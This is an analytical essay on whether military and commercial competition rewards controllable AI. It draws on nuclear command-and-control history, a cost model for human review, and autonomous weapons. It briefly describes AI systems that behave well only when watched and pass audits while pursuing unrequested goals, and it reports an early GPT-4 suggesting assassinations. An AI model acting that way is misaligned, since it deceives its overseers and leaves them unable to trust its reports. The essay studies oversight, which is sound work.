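# Controllability as a Competitive Advantage in Military and Commercial AI

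## The claim that competition rewards controllable AI

Controllability is the ability to monitor what an artificial intelligence (AI) system does and take corrective action when needed. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's behaviour so that it pursues the objectives its owner sets. Both definitions follow the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), in which President Trump made the two properties a condition for AI in American national security agencies. Researchers disagree about how competition among the armies and companies that buy AI affects human control. Some expect it to push people out of decisions, since waiting for a person takes time. Others expect buyers to prefer machines they can predict, steer and stop, which would give developers who offer control a selling point.

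The speed-pressure argument starts from the fact that machines decide faster than people. If two rivals field similar systems and only one waits for a human to approve each action, that one acts later and loses the engagement, the trade or the customer. It can drop the approval step or keep losing, even if both rivals would rather keep people in charge. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, describes the military version as a security dilemma in which one state automates to be safer, its rivals feel less safe and automate too, and all of them end up with less control over a war. He quotes Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who asked how the United States should respond if an enemy's "Terminators" made decisions faster than American teams of people and machines, "even if they're bad". The Department of War (2026) made a version of the argument official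 policy in its January 2026 AI strategy, which told commanders that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means the match between what an AI system does and what the people responsible for it intend.

The counterclaim is that an AI its owner cannot predict or stop is a worse weapon, a worse product and a legal risk. A commander who cannot tell what a drone will do near friendly troops has to keep it away from them or not use it. In a civilian case, the software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests, then missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals and swamped doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing the tool was partly predicting diagnoses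 that had already been made. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use this example in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) to explain why AI spreads slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. They expect market forces to be the main thing keeping people in charge, because "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) notes that the European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, including the power to override them, so a company without that power has a legal problem even if nothing goes wrong.

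Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, so their optimism does not answer Work's question. Some military evidence does support them. Scharre points out that armed forces routinely accept equipment that is bigger, heavier or more awkward than the commercial equivalent because it survives rougher conditions. But this preference weakens under a deadline. While developing the V-22 Osprey, a tilting-rotor aircraft, managers ran 33 of 103 planned tests of one aerodynamic hazard. That hazard later caused a crash that killed 19 American service members. Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, has if anything increased the time pressure. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that he counted obstacles in testing and contracting among "operational risks".

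### Alignment as a selling point

Leopold Aschenbrenner, an AI researcher, made an early and blunt version of the counterclaim in 2023. He told people who want to win the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work), including those who mainly want to beat China, that they should spend more on alignment in order to win. He argued that as AI grows more powerful, governments, journalists, company boards and the public will respond much as they did to covid, late and clumsily but with great force. They will not let anyone deploy a system that they think has a one-in-ten chance of destroying humanity, just as a drug regulator would not approve a medicine with those odds. Developers meanwhile depend on people to judge whether a system behaves well, and people cannot judge plans or programs too complicated for them to follow. A developer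 might therefore build an AGI but be unable to convince anyone that it is safe to switch on, so whoever can show convincing evidence of control will deploy first.

This theory depends less on customers than on someone outside the company who is alarmed enough to block a release and has the power to do so.

Another version of the counterclaim concerns ordinary profit. An alignment tax is the performance, money or time that a developer gives up to make an AI system behave as intended. Some writers on AI safety contrast this with an "alignment windfall", which is spending on alignment that a company expects to raise its profits within about a year. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the answers they prefer. This is expensive but pays for itself, because few customers want a model without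 it. An early form of OpenAI's GPT-4, tuned only for helpfulness, proposed assassinations when a tester asked how to slow down AI progress. The writers' most detailed example, which they consider the best so far, is Elicit, a company that sells an AI research assistant. The assistant splits a research question into small steps that a user can inspect. Elicit's customers stake their reputations on the answers, so being able to check them makes the product better for those customers.

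People who like the idea of windfalls admit that a start-up can pursue only the windfalls it knows about, and that in a tight race its managers will see any remaining tax as waste to cut.

The standard reply to both versions is that buyers pay only for the safety they can notice. If a chatbot insults people, its maker quickly hears about it and has a strong reason to fix it. But a system that behaves badly only when customers can't see it sells just as well as one that always behaves well. Commercial pressure therefore first improves the behavior customers can see. A board of directors could be satisfied with an AI that reports good results and passes its audits while doing something nobody asked for, and a company that has dealt with every complaint may mistake the absence of new ones for proof of safety. Aschenbrenner's defenders answer that he was counting on governments and the press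 as well as customers, and that alarmed governments may insist on tests that catch what customers miss. That is possible, but the argument then depends on such tests existing and on officials being willing to delay a valuable product when the results are ambiguous.

Buyers may also notice that a system is hard to control and not mind, because the harm falls on other people. Economists call this an externality. Narayanan and Kapoor are confident in markets, but they list many American industries that raced to the bottom on safety, including garment factories, meatpacking, steamboats and mines. Owners could pass the cost of accidents to workers and customers, who had trouble judging the danger beforehand. The races ended once regulators made the owners bear that cost. Narayanan and Kapoor also contrast transport with social media. After a crash, people can usually work out whose vehicle failed,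 and the maker's reputation suffers. Harm from a social media feed is much harder to trace to the company that runs it, and they think those companies have arguably taken less care as a result.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect AI to widen this gap. In their theory, the cost of having a machine do a task keeps falling as computing power grows, while the cost of checking the result barely changes because it depends on human time. More and more work ends up in what they call the "Runaway Risk Zone", where automating is cheap and checking is unaffordable. Deploying unchecked systems there becomes "privately rational" because the company keeps the gains and spreads the risk. Yet they also tell companies to treat checking as a competitive advantage. When anyone can produce output for almost nothing, they argue, firms that can vouch for their output and insure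 it are scarce. Both predictions can come true in different markets. A firm that vouches for its work will do well where customers can tell the difference or where somebody makes its rivals pay for their failures, but in other markets checking only adds to its costs.

### Predicting, stopping and approving

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing three things a buyer might want. The first is predictable behaviour, so that the system does in the field what its tests led the owner to expect. The second is the power to steer or stop the system, which is what steerability and controllability mean. The third is human approval of each action before the system takes it. A system can easily have some of these without the others. A gun that shoots down incoming rockets can be very predictable and have an off switch, though nobody approves the individual shots. An AI office assistant that asks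 permission before every email may still be erratic, and its owner may not know how to correct it.

The argument that pressure for speed weakens control applies mainly to approval, because only approval makes the system wait every time. A buyer can pay for predictability and a stop button but drop the approval step. Both sides of the debate would then be partly right, because competition would reward some forms of control and discourage another.

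Programmers already behave a bit like this. Anthropic, an AI developer, studied how people use Claude Code, its coding agent (an AI system that carries out many steps of a task by itself). New users let it run without approving individual steps in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%, according to the summary in CFA UK's *Technology and Innovation Community*. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, and on the most complex tasks the agent stopped to ask a question more than twice as often as a person stopped it. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* covers the same study and describes the rise in interruptions as slight. The study therefore clearly shows that experienced users give the agent more freedom, but it is much weaker evidence that they watch it more closely. The figures also don't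 show how many mistakes either group missed.

Narayanan and Kapoor think requiring human approval of every action is an extreme form of oversight and mostly a bad one. It gives up much of the benefit of automation, so the reviewer either becomes a rubber stamp or loses out to a less safe competitor. On this narrow point they agree with the speed-pressure argument. They instead want controls that act only occasionally: audits before and after deployment, live monitoring that calls in a person when something looks odd, limits on what a system can access, actions that people can reverse, and circuit breakers that halt everything past a set threshold.

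Dropping human approval is a smaller loss because approval does not usually work. Human oversight is useful only if a person has the authority, time and information to approve, correct or stop what a system does, and someone with the authority may lack the other two. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control over AI, cites reports of officers in an active conflict who approved an AI system's targets in as little as twenty seconds, mostly to confirm a demographic detail. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes where this leads as a reflexive "accept, accept, accept". Opinions differ on how far this has happened in the American armed forces. Ved Shinde, writing in the Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race*, credits the US targeting software Maven with making targeting decisions ten times faster without any loss of analytical judgement.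 Critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 warned that targeting may become faster than people can check it, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

Part of the problem is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without adequately checking it. Mitchell and colleagues describe how AI agents make this worse. An agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them, and asks for permission so often that the user stops paying attention to what the requests contain. Experienced developers take shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will do exactly what its plan lays out. Operators also lose skills, because the more a machine does by itself, the less practice they get and the less prepared they are when it fails. Lisanne Bainbridge called this the irony of automation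 in 1983. Mitchell and colleagues' paper is a position paper, and some of its evidence on AI agents consists of developers' own accounts, though the research on older kinds of automation goes back decades. They want to repair oversight with deliberate pauses, staff rotation and regular practice at doing the work by hand.

*The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026), by contrast, argues that human judgment becomes "window dressing" when AI agents run much of the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. It also argues that insisting on human judgment distracts from safeguards that might work. It makes an exception for some risks, such as a one-way attack drone misidentifying an object, where a person can still help. The argument seems right when a human reviewer catches almost nothing. But it is also convenient for anyone who wants to save the reviewer's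 time, and an army that removes the reviewer without adding the other safeguards only becomes less able to notice mistakes.

### When a human review is worth its cost

A simple rule makes the buyer's choice easier to follow. It is an illustration made for this text, and the numbers are invented. Human review pays, for the buyer, when

*p* × *r* × *s* × *L* > *g*

where *p* is the chance of a serious error per task, *r* the share of those errors the reviewer catches, *L* the loss per error, *s* the share of that loss the buyer bears, and *g* the cost of the review, including delay.

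Suppose a company's AI agent handles large payments, and one task in a thousand goes badly wrong, losing $100,000. Without review, the expected loss is $100 a task. A reviewer who catches 80% of the errors prevents $80 of that. If the company bears the whole loss and review costs $20 a task, it should keep the reviewer. The table shows the effect of changing one term at a time.

| Case | *p* | *r* | *s* | Saving to the buyer per task | Worth $20? |
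|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.001 | 0.8 | 1 | $80 | Yes |
| Buyer bears a fifth of the loss | 0.001 | 0.8 | 0.2 | $16 | No |
| Reviewer catches one error in ten | 0.001 | 0.1 | 1 | $10 | No |
| Errors are ten times rarer | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 1 | $8 | No |

The buyer drops the reviewer in each of the last three rows, but the consequences for other people are very different. When the buyer bears only a fifth of the loss, the review still prevents $80 of harm for $20, but the buyer cancels it because most of the benefit goes to strangers. A court or regulator could fix this externality by making the buyer bear more than a quarter of the loss. When the reviewer catches only one error in ten, liability does not help, since the buyer already bears the whole loss. The review is mostly for show because $90 of expected loss gets through anyway, and the money would do more good spent on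 a better check.

Dropping the review is reasonable when errors are ten times rarer, provided the buyer knows how rare they are, which is hard to establish. A system that makes a serious error once in a thousand tasks on average has a better than one-in-three chance of completing its first thousand without one, and by then its owner may have concluded that it makes none.

The terms also affect each other. As errors become rarer, reviewers see fewer of them and pay less attention, so *r* tends to fall along with *p*. If both fall to the values in the table, the review saves $1. Similarly, *s* falls when *L* becomes very large, because a company cannot lose more than it owns. A firm worth $1 billion that causes $100 billion of damage bears at most 1% of it. Private incentives to review are therefore weakest for the largest disasters. Those are the ones Aschenbrenner had in mind, which is probably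 why he included governments.

The same calculation makes a stronger case for a stop button. Suppose that automatic monitoring, with a person on call, costs 50 cents a task and catches half the serious errors in time. Even a buyer who bears only a fifth of the loss saves $10 for those 50 cents. Such a buyer will sensibly drop the reviewer and keep the monitoring. But the saving depends on catching errors while they can still be corrected, which is sometimes possible with a bank payment but impossible once a missile has hit the wrong building.

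Finally, the speed-pressure argument is correct for close defence, where *g* can be enormous. In an office *g* is mostly wages, but on a ship under missile attack it includes the chance of losing the ship during the review. Scharre notes that armed forces already automate this kind of defence because the attack comes too fast for anything else. If waiting adds one percentage point to the chance of losing a $1 billion ship, review costs $10 million per decision. With the starting values for *p*, *r* and *s*, review would pay only if each serious error cost more than $12.5 billion.

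Some errors in war might do that much harm, however. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends a human backstop for key military decisions because of the risk of a "flash war", in which a small AI mistake sets off retaliation before anyone can step in. The name comes from the flash crash of 2010, when automated trading helped cause a sudden plunge in share prices. Financial regulators responded with circuit breakers, which stop trading for a fixed period if prices move too quickly. Every trader has to stop at the same moment, so nobody loses by pausing. Scharre points out that states have no regulator above them, so they would have to agree on any such pause among themselves.

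## Central control of nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons offer the strongest historical evidence for the counterclaim. The United States and the Soviet Union were military rivals for four decades, and a missile from one could reach the other in about half an hour. Yet the United States put a great deal of money and effort into making its officers wait for the president's order, rather than letting whoever was nearest the weapon fire it. Rivalry under time pressure therefore does not always push people out of decisions.

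Peter Feaver, an American political scientist, called the task of controlling nuclear weapons the always/never problem. The weapons must always work when a legitimate authority orders their use and never work without such an order, and measures for one can weaken the other. A lock that stops a thief will also stop a loyal officer who hasn't received the code. Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, add that American leaders wanted much tighter civilian control over these weapons than over ordinary ones, which made the problem harder. Under civilian control, the order must come from a politician who may be asleep, on an aeroplane or dead when the attack comes, whereas a steady general stationed beside the missiles might satisfy both requirements.

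The Americans aimed for positive control, an arrangement in which nobody can use a weapon unless a legitimate authority sends an explicit order. (Some specialists call this negative control, and keep "positive control" for the assurance that weapons will fire when ordered.)

### From the president to the weapon

In the 1950s, Strategic Air Command, which ran the American long-range bombers, developed an early form of central control. Its bombers were easy to destroy on the ground, so it wanted them in the air at the first sign of an attack, but those signs were often wrong. Under a procedure originally named Fail Safe, crews took off on warning and flew to a fixed point outside Soviet airspace. They turned back there unless they had received a coded radio order to continue, which more than one crew member had to check against codes carried on board. If a radio broke or the Soviets jammed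 it, the United States would lose one bomber's attack, but the crew would not start a war by mistake.

The ability to recall its bombers let Strategic Air Command act faster. It could launch them on a doubtful warning because launching did not yet commit it to an attack. Without recall, a commander would have to be sure of the warning before sending them.

A missile cannot be recalled, so its controls have to work before launch. The crew receives a coded message and compares part of it with sealed codes from a safe to check whether the order came from the right headquarters. A two-person rule prevents anyone from carrying out a critical step alone. In the launch centres for Minuteman, the main American land-based missile, two officers have to turn keys at the same time in switches too far apart for one person to reach both. Normally a second crew in another centre has to do the same.

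If one officer in 10,000 would fire without orders, the chance that both officers in a random pair would be willing to is about one in 100 million, provided neither persuades the other. But requiring a second officer also makes the weapon a little less dependable. If each would obey a valid order 95% of the time, both would do so only about 90% of the time.

A permissive action link is a coded lock on a nuclear weapon. A higher headquarters keeps the code and sends it with the order to fire. The weapon's arming circuit works only after the crew enters the code. The two-person rule fails if both people conspire, but the lock holds even if everyone at the base does, as long as the code is kept elsewhere. The earliest models were mechanical combination locks with three digits. Later ones take six or twelve digits and disable the weapon after too many wrong guesses. A thief with ten guesses at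 a twelve-digit code has one chance in 100 billion. Designers expected thieves to try to bypass the lock, so they buried it deep inside the weapon and made the weapon become useless if anyone tampers with it.

These measures confirm that an order is genuine, but none of them restrains a president, and the crew has no authority to judge whether the order is wise.

### Who wanted the locks

In late 1960, members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured American nuclear weapons storage sites in Europe with Harold Agnew, a scientist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. At a West German airbase, Agnew found German fighter-bombers armed with American nuclear bombs. German pilots had practical control of them, and a young American soldier stood guard. Agnew asked the soldier what he would do if the pilots came running out to take off without permission. The soldier wasn't sure, so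 Agnew told him to shoot at the bombs. *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety* (Burr, 2014) takes this story from a documentary that Sandia, another weapons laboratory, made about its own work.

President Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending nuclear weapons to the NATO allies until there were plans to fit locks, according to the National Security Archive. Kennedy also wondered whether the existing arrangements were legal. The Joint Chiefs of Staff were much less worried. They argued that no single device could increase both safety and readiness, and that the weapons in Europe were safe enough given what the forces had to do with them. An official named Pender, quoted by OpEdNews, felt after reading one of their papers that units in the field would use nuclear weapons "when and how they see fit", without waiting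 for the president.

In May 1962 Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, priced five versions of a crash programme to fit locks to nuclear weapons in NATO. The cheapest, at $2.9 million, covered the Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey and the allied aircraft on the quickest alert. The most expensive, at $23.4 million, covered all the nuclear weapons sent to NATO forces, including those of American units. Eight days later Kennedy ordered the most expensive version. The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) contains his order and Wiesner's memo. The locks cost less than 0.05 per cent of annual US defence spending, which was then around $50 billion. The money came from the Atomic Energy Commission's budget rather than the armed services'.

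Wiesner thought the locks would probably stop a lone psychotic and would deter a unit from firing on its own during a crisis. He acknowledged that they could not guarantee a weapon would stay useless if an organised group seized it. To preserve the services' readiness, he suggested that any level of command could hold the code and that, in an emergency, the government could release it to the American custodians in the field, who would then be just as ready to fire as before.

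Lemnitzer (1962), in *Joint Chiefs of Staff Briefing NATO Nuclear Capabilities and Problem Areas*, reported to Bundy that by September the Joint Chiefs had sent the secretary of defense a schedule for installing the locks and Sandia had produced one new device in six weeks. The American headquarters in Europe also had to send surprise practice messages to the weapon sites and report what went wrong, because a locked weapon is useless if the code cannot reach it.

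The Cuban missile crisis came a month later, before the Jupiter missiles in Turkey had locks. Washington ordered the American commander there to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone fire them without Kennedy's permission. In March 1963 the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave top priority to the locks for weapons in Europe. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) put off a decision on locks for the U.S.-based Minuteman missiles until a feasibility report was ready. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, told Burr that these missiles had no locking codes until 1977. Elsewhere, Blair said that Strategic Air Command had set the codes to eight zeros so that they could not delay a launch, which the Air Force denies. In 1974 the secretary of defense learned that many of the shorter-range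 weapons in Europe still had no locks.

The services reacted in much the same way to warnings about accidents. In the early 1970s two Sandia scientists, Glenn Fowler and Robert Peurifoy, showed officials circuit boards that had burned in nuclear weapons accidents and explained how a fire might arm a bomb. According to Burr, they met with antagonism. One senior Pentagon official, a former Sandia employee, reportedly answered, "It's our stockpile. We think it's safe." In the 1980s safety experts wanted the new warhead for the Trident submarine missile to contain an explosive less likely to go off in an accident. This explosive was heavier, so each missile would have had to carry fewer warheads or fly a shorter distance, and the Navy overruled the experts.

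Civilian leaders, alarmed by a congressional visit, imposed the locks. Competition with the Soviet Union did not produce them and was the services' main argument against them. The missiles that mattered most for fighting the Soviet Union were the last to get locks.

This history partly supports the counterclaim. American officers eventually warmed to the locks because they could spread locked weapons around Europe in a crisis, making them harder for an enemy to destroy, with less worry about who might seize them. Kennedy had also made plans for locks a condition of further shipments, so making weapons controllable helped the services deploy them. Allies made demands too. The Italian government wanted "control in the use" of any nuclear weapon on its soil, according to the National Security Archive. This looks a lot like Aschenbrenner's theory, with Kennedy and the allies as the alarmed outsiders.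 There is much less evidence that commanders asked for locks because they made the weapons better.

### Authority given in advance

While engineers were designing locks for nuclear weapons, presidents were also giving generals permission to fire them without asking, a practice called predelegation. The National Security Archive recounts that President Eisenhower first gave this permission for weapons meant to shoot down bombers over American territory, and soon came to support broader instructions. Air defence was the easiest case to justify because a defender has very little time to hit a bomber, and because the warheads would explode mostly over the United States and Canada, where they were less likely to widen a war than over Russia.

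Almost no documents on the wider delegation were public until the National Security Archive published *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). It describes guidelines that Eisenhower approved in May 1957, which covered attacks by sea or air that left no time to consult him. By late 1959, according to the Archive, the commanders with this authority included the heads of Strategic Air Command and of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic.

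The permission came with conditions. One paragraph of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* applies only if a nuclear attack on the United States has occurred, procedures approved by the president have confirmed it, and the commander cannot reach the Joint Chiefs. The government still keeps secret what he could do then. *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* told the Atlantic commander to warn his aircrews that headquarters might recall them before they reached the target area. This seems to reverse the Fail Safe rule, under which a crew turns back unless it hears an order to continue. If the radio fails, a crew that flies on unless recalled will bomb its target instead of going home.

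Eisenhower disliked the arrangement even as he approved it. The National Security Archive reports that he worried the commanders would pass the authority further down, such as to the general commanding the Seventh Army in Europe. At a meeting in June 1958 he recalled Clausewitz's point that war is a political act, so civilian authorities can be expected to seek control of it. He had reason to worry. In 1957 Curtis LeMay, then head of Strategic Air Command, told a presidential commission that if he saw Soviet planes massing for an attack he would "knock the shit out of them before they take off", although no delegation allowed him to do so on those terms.

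Feaver and Geers count up to seven senior commanders who held some such authority between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations. General Lauris Norstad, NATO's top commander, had it during the Cuban crisis in case the Soviet Union attacked Western Europe. A month earlier, the Joint Chiefs' briefing for Bundy had stressed that nobody could use American weapons in Europe before the president authorised it. Both statements could be true, since Norstad's authority came from the president, but the briefing made presidential control sound tighter than it was. Plans from the Johnson years went further, providing under certain circumstances for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or missing. In 1968 Johnson's advisers proposed tailoring the response to the country that had attacked, and answering a conventional attack without nuclear weapons.

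Feaver and Geers call advance delegation "essentially free" compared with communications that could survive any attack, and the president can write the conditions as tightly as he likes. It also keeps the legal authority with an elected leader, who can take charge again if communications are restored. But it does not work if the weapons are locked and the code is in Washington. A commander who has to act when Washington is gone needs everything required to give a valid order, so only his honesty stops him from giving an invalid one that looks valid to everybody below him. The two-person rule had a similar weakness. According to Blair, two Minuteman officers acting together could have composed an authentic-looking launch order for the entire strategic missile force.

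In *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, Arceneaux (2023) argues that letting lower commanders use nuclear weapons early in a crisis makes nuclear use more likely, even if neither side crosses the other's red lines. A force that is always ready to fire has fewer barriers against firing by mistake.

Submarines are even harder to reconcile with the counterclaim. American missile submarines went without externally coded locks for decades, because radio messages reach a submerged submarine slowly and unreliably, and no ally or mob was likely to seize one at sea. The Navy relied instead on procedures that needed several keys and the cooperation of much of the crew. In the 1990s it added a control that requires a code from outside the boat. Britain has not, and the crews of its Trident submarines can physically launch without a code from London. Each submarine carries a handwritten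 letter from the prime minister, with instructions in case an attack has destroyed the government. The Royal Navy objected to locks in the 1960s partly because they implied that senior officers might disobey orders.

The Soviet Union went furthest towards automation with Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) gives the usual account of how it worked. If the system detected a nuclear attack, it tried to contact the Soviet General Staff. If nobody replied, it transferred launch authority to local commanders and fired rockets that broadcast the order to strike the United States. On this account, people were still involved in the launch, but the system had taken over the leaders' decision about whether to retaliate. Experts disagree about how Perimeter functioned and whether it was ever fully deployed.

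Perimeter may also have made the Soviet leadership more patient. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on it, later argued that leaders who knew retaliation was certain could wait when a warning looked doubtful. Without Perimeter, they might have felt they had to launch at once or lose the chance. If he was right, the system strengthened human control before an attack, even though it loosened that control afterward.

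### What a state can afford to wait for

In most of these cases, a government gave up control because it feared it could not strike back. Horowitz, who worked on new military technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, applies the same idea to AI. He expects a state to take more risks with automation the less confident it is in its second strike, meaning its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack.

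The earlier rule for human review explains why, since *g*, the cost of a check, includes delay. A nuclear error would be equally terrible with a bomber or a submarine, but *g* differs between them. When missiles are approaching a bomber on a runway, delay might mean losing the bomber, or the country's whole deterrent if every bomber is on a runway. For a submarine that the enemy cannot find, a few hours' delay does almost no harm.

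The locks cost only $23.4 million because the United States was spending far more on submarines, hardened silos and command posts that stayed in the air around the clock, all of which gave a president time. A country that buys only the locks guards against unauthorized use but makes it less certain that its weapons can be used when ordered.

The dates fit reasonably well with the idea that governments delegate launch authority when they fear a first strike could destroy their leaders or weapons, and take it back when that fear eases. American delegation began when bombers sat on open airfields and one attack could have destroyed Washington before anyone gave an order. In 1976, with submarines on constant patrol, the government reportedly planned to revoke some or all of that authority, and the Minuteman codes came a year later. Feaver and Geers caution that nobody outside government knows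 whether any delegation survives today, and that American planners were still discussing it in the 1980s. The Soviet Union built Perimeter when it feared that new American missiles in Europe could kill its leaders within minutes. North Korea, whose arsenal is small and exposed, passed a law in 2022 that calls for an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers its command system, though the law does not specify whether a machine or an officer would carry it out.

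Submarines don't quite fit this pattern, since they are the hardest nuclear weapons to destroy and yet had the weakest locks. Navies worried that the launch order might never arrive, because a submarine can survive a war that kills everyone authorized to send it. A state therefore has to worry about losing its communications as well as its weapons, and buying more weapons helps only with the loss of weapons. In the 1950s the United States had far more bombs than the Soviet Union and still delegated the authority to use them.

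Fear of a first strike is one explanation, but Horowitz thinks that autocrats may also want machines because they distrust their own soldiers, who might refuse an order to fire. Russia has announced Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear-armed torpedo, and Russian sources have talked about uncrewed nuclear bombers. Horowitz links this interest to Russia's weaker conventional forces, but a government that fears a mutiny would like such weapons too. The American Air Force chose differently for its new B-21 bomber. Robin Rand, the general in charge of its nuclear forces in 2016, said he liked having a "man in the loop" very much, particularly for nuclear missions. This is about the clearest case in the nuclear record of a commander preferring human control without a president imposing it, and it comes from a country with a very secure second strike.

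### Promises about AI

Several governments have promised to keep AI away from the decision to use nuclear weapons. The 2022 *Nuclear Posture Review* committed the United States to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States made a similar joint statement that year. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, the first time their countries had said so together. Their statement includes no means of verification and does not cover early-warning systems.

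Congress wrote a related principle into the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, which Biden signed in December 2024. The act says it is American policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the checks that an order is genuine and the requirement for positive human action to carry out a president's decision. This policy statement is weaker than a ban. A 2023 bill would have barred federal money for any system that launched nuclear weapons without meaningful human control, but it did not pass.

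Writing in spring 2026, Horowitz lists France, China, Britain and the United States, but not Russia, as states that have said they will not integrate AI into key nuclear decisions. He reports that senior American officials have sounded unenthusiastic about putting AI into the core of the nuclear system, and he thinks countries could agree on human control of launches even while using AI to recognise patterns in warning data. The Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain, an international expert group, has gone further by proposing legally binding limits.

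These promises are easiest for states that already had little wish to automate. Horowitz concedes that a country worried about its second strike may refuse to sign, because it could consider an automatic trigger worth the risk. Such countries are also the most likely to build another Perimeter.

A person can also remain in the decision without exercising independent judgement. In 1983 a Soviet warning system gave a false alarm of incoming American missiles, and the officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a malfunction. A government that promised only to keep the launch decision human could replace Petrov with an AI model and still keep its promise, even if the person giving the order relied on the model's output. The American wording from 2022 is better because it includes "informing" the president. But even a watch officer who keeps his job may trust a machine too much. This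 is especially risky in nuclear warning, where there is no large set of real attacks on which to train or test the model.

Horowitz also makes the optimistic case. Armies want weapons that work and leaders hate to limit their own options, so it is not obvious why either would hand a launch decision to a machine. Software that recognised a launch sooner could give a president more time to think. He admits that there is almost no evidence yet on how armed forces will use AI in nuclear systems, so for now his argument about second strikes is a well-reasoned prediction. He adds that faster conventional war could also put pressure on nuclear control. A government that expects to lose a war fought at machine speed may delegate authority to use its nuclear weapons in advance, even if its nuclear systems use no AI.

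### Weapons that get used every day

Armies use most other weapons far more often than nuclear weapons, and mistakes with them do less harm. Feaver and Geers compared nuclear war with cyberattacks to examine this difference. They argue that the always/never problem hardly arises for cyberattacks because the United States is under some form of attack almost constantly and tolerates most of it. The damage is often temporary, and the country can survive a failure to respond to one attack and usually a wrong response as well.

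Feaver and Geers argue that lower stakes weaken the case for delegating offensive cyber action. Presidents accepted the dangers of nuclear delegation because the alternative might have been national destruction. A cyber commander cannot make that argument, and may not even know who attacked him. The case for delegating defence is stronger. An attack can do its damage before anyone has looked at the evidence, so some automation is inevitable, and blocking malicious code does not require knowing who sent it. Feaver and Geers expect leaders to delegate actions that stay on their own networks, much as Eisenhower began with air defence.

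Presidential approval also cannot be extended to ordinary weapons. A president can spend ten minutes on a single nuclear decision, but if an army made 1,000 strike decisions a day, giving each one ten minutes would take him nearly a week without sleep. Much more junior people must therefore hold authority over ordinary weapons, and they have less time and their mistakes attract less attention. Presidents also can't design the controls themselves. Kennedy personally chose among five plans for locking bombs in Europe, but no president will choose the locks for every type of drone.

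Some nuclear control methods are easier to apply to drones than others. An army can authenticate commands to a drone, or fit it with a lock that makes it useless to whoever captures it. The Fail Safe rule, under which a bomber turned back if it lost radio contact, is harder to apply. Strategic Air Command could accept that rule because it hoped never to fight. But if an enemy jams radios every day, drones that follow the rule will turn back every day, and their owner will want some that continue their missions without contact.

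But frequent use gives commanders a record of how a weapon behaves in war, which nuclear planners never had. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft after their crews trusted the system's target identification too much. Horowitz treats this as a case of automation bias, and expects people's confidence in a technology to move closer to its real performance as they gain experience with it. Commanders can then refuse a weapon because of how it recently performed in war, which is a better basis for preferring control than anyone has had with nuclear weapons since 1945.

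## Autonomous missiles and drones that commanders refused or bought

Commanders can be unwilling to fire a weapon even if it has never failed in combat. From 1982 to 1994 the US Navy carried the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, which a ship or submarine could fire at an area beyond the horizon where Soviet ships might be. The missile then flew a search pattern and attacked the ship it found with its radar. In *Army of None*, Scharre calls it the first operational fully autonomous weapon, meaning one that finds, chooses and attacks a target while nobody can intervene. The Navy never used it in combat, and Bryan McGrath, a retired officer who trained on it in the 1980s, told Scharre that it was "a weapon we just didn't want to fire".

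McGrath worried about what could change while the missile was in flight. The missile's range exceeded the distance at which the ship's sensors could detect a target, so a helicopter or patrol aircraft had to find the target first. Suppose a missile flies at 500 knots towards a ship 250 nautical miles away. The flight takes half an hour, and a ship doing 30 knots can travel 15 miles in that time, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 700 square nautical miles. If the sighting was already an hour old at launch, the circle is nine times as large. The missile could search the circle, but it couldn't reliably distinguish a Soviet warship from a merchant ship. A commander might have accepted the risk of hitting the wrong ship in an all-out war with the Soviet navy, but he was unlikely to get permission to fire in a smaller conflict.

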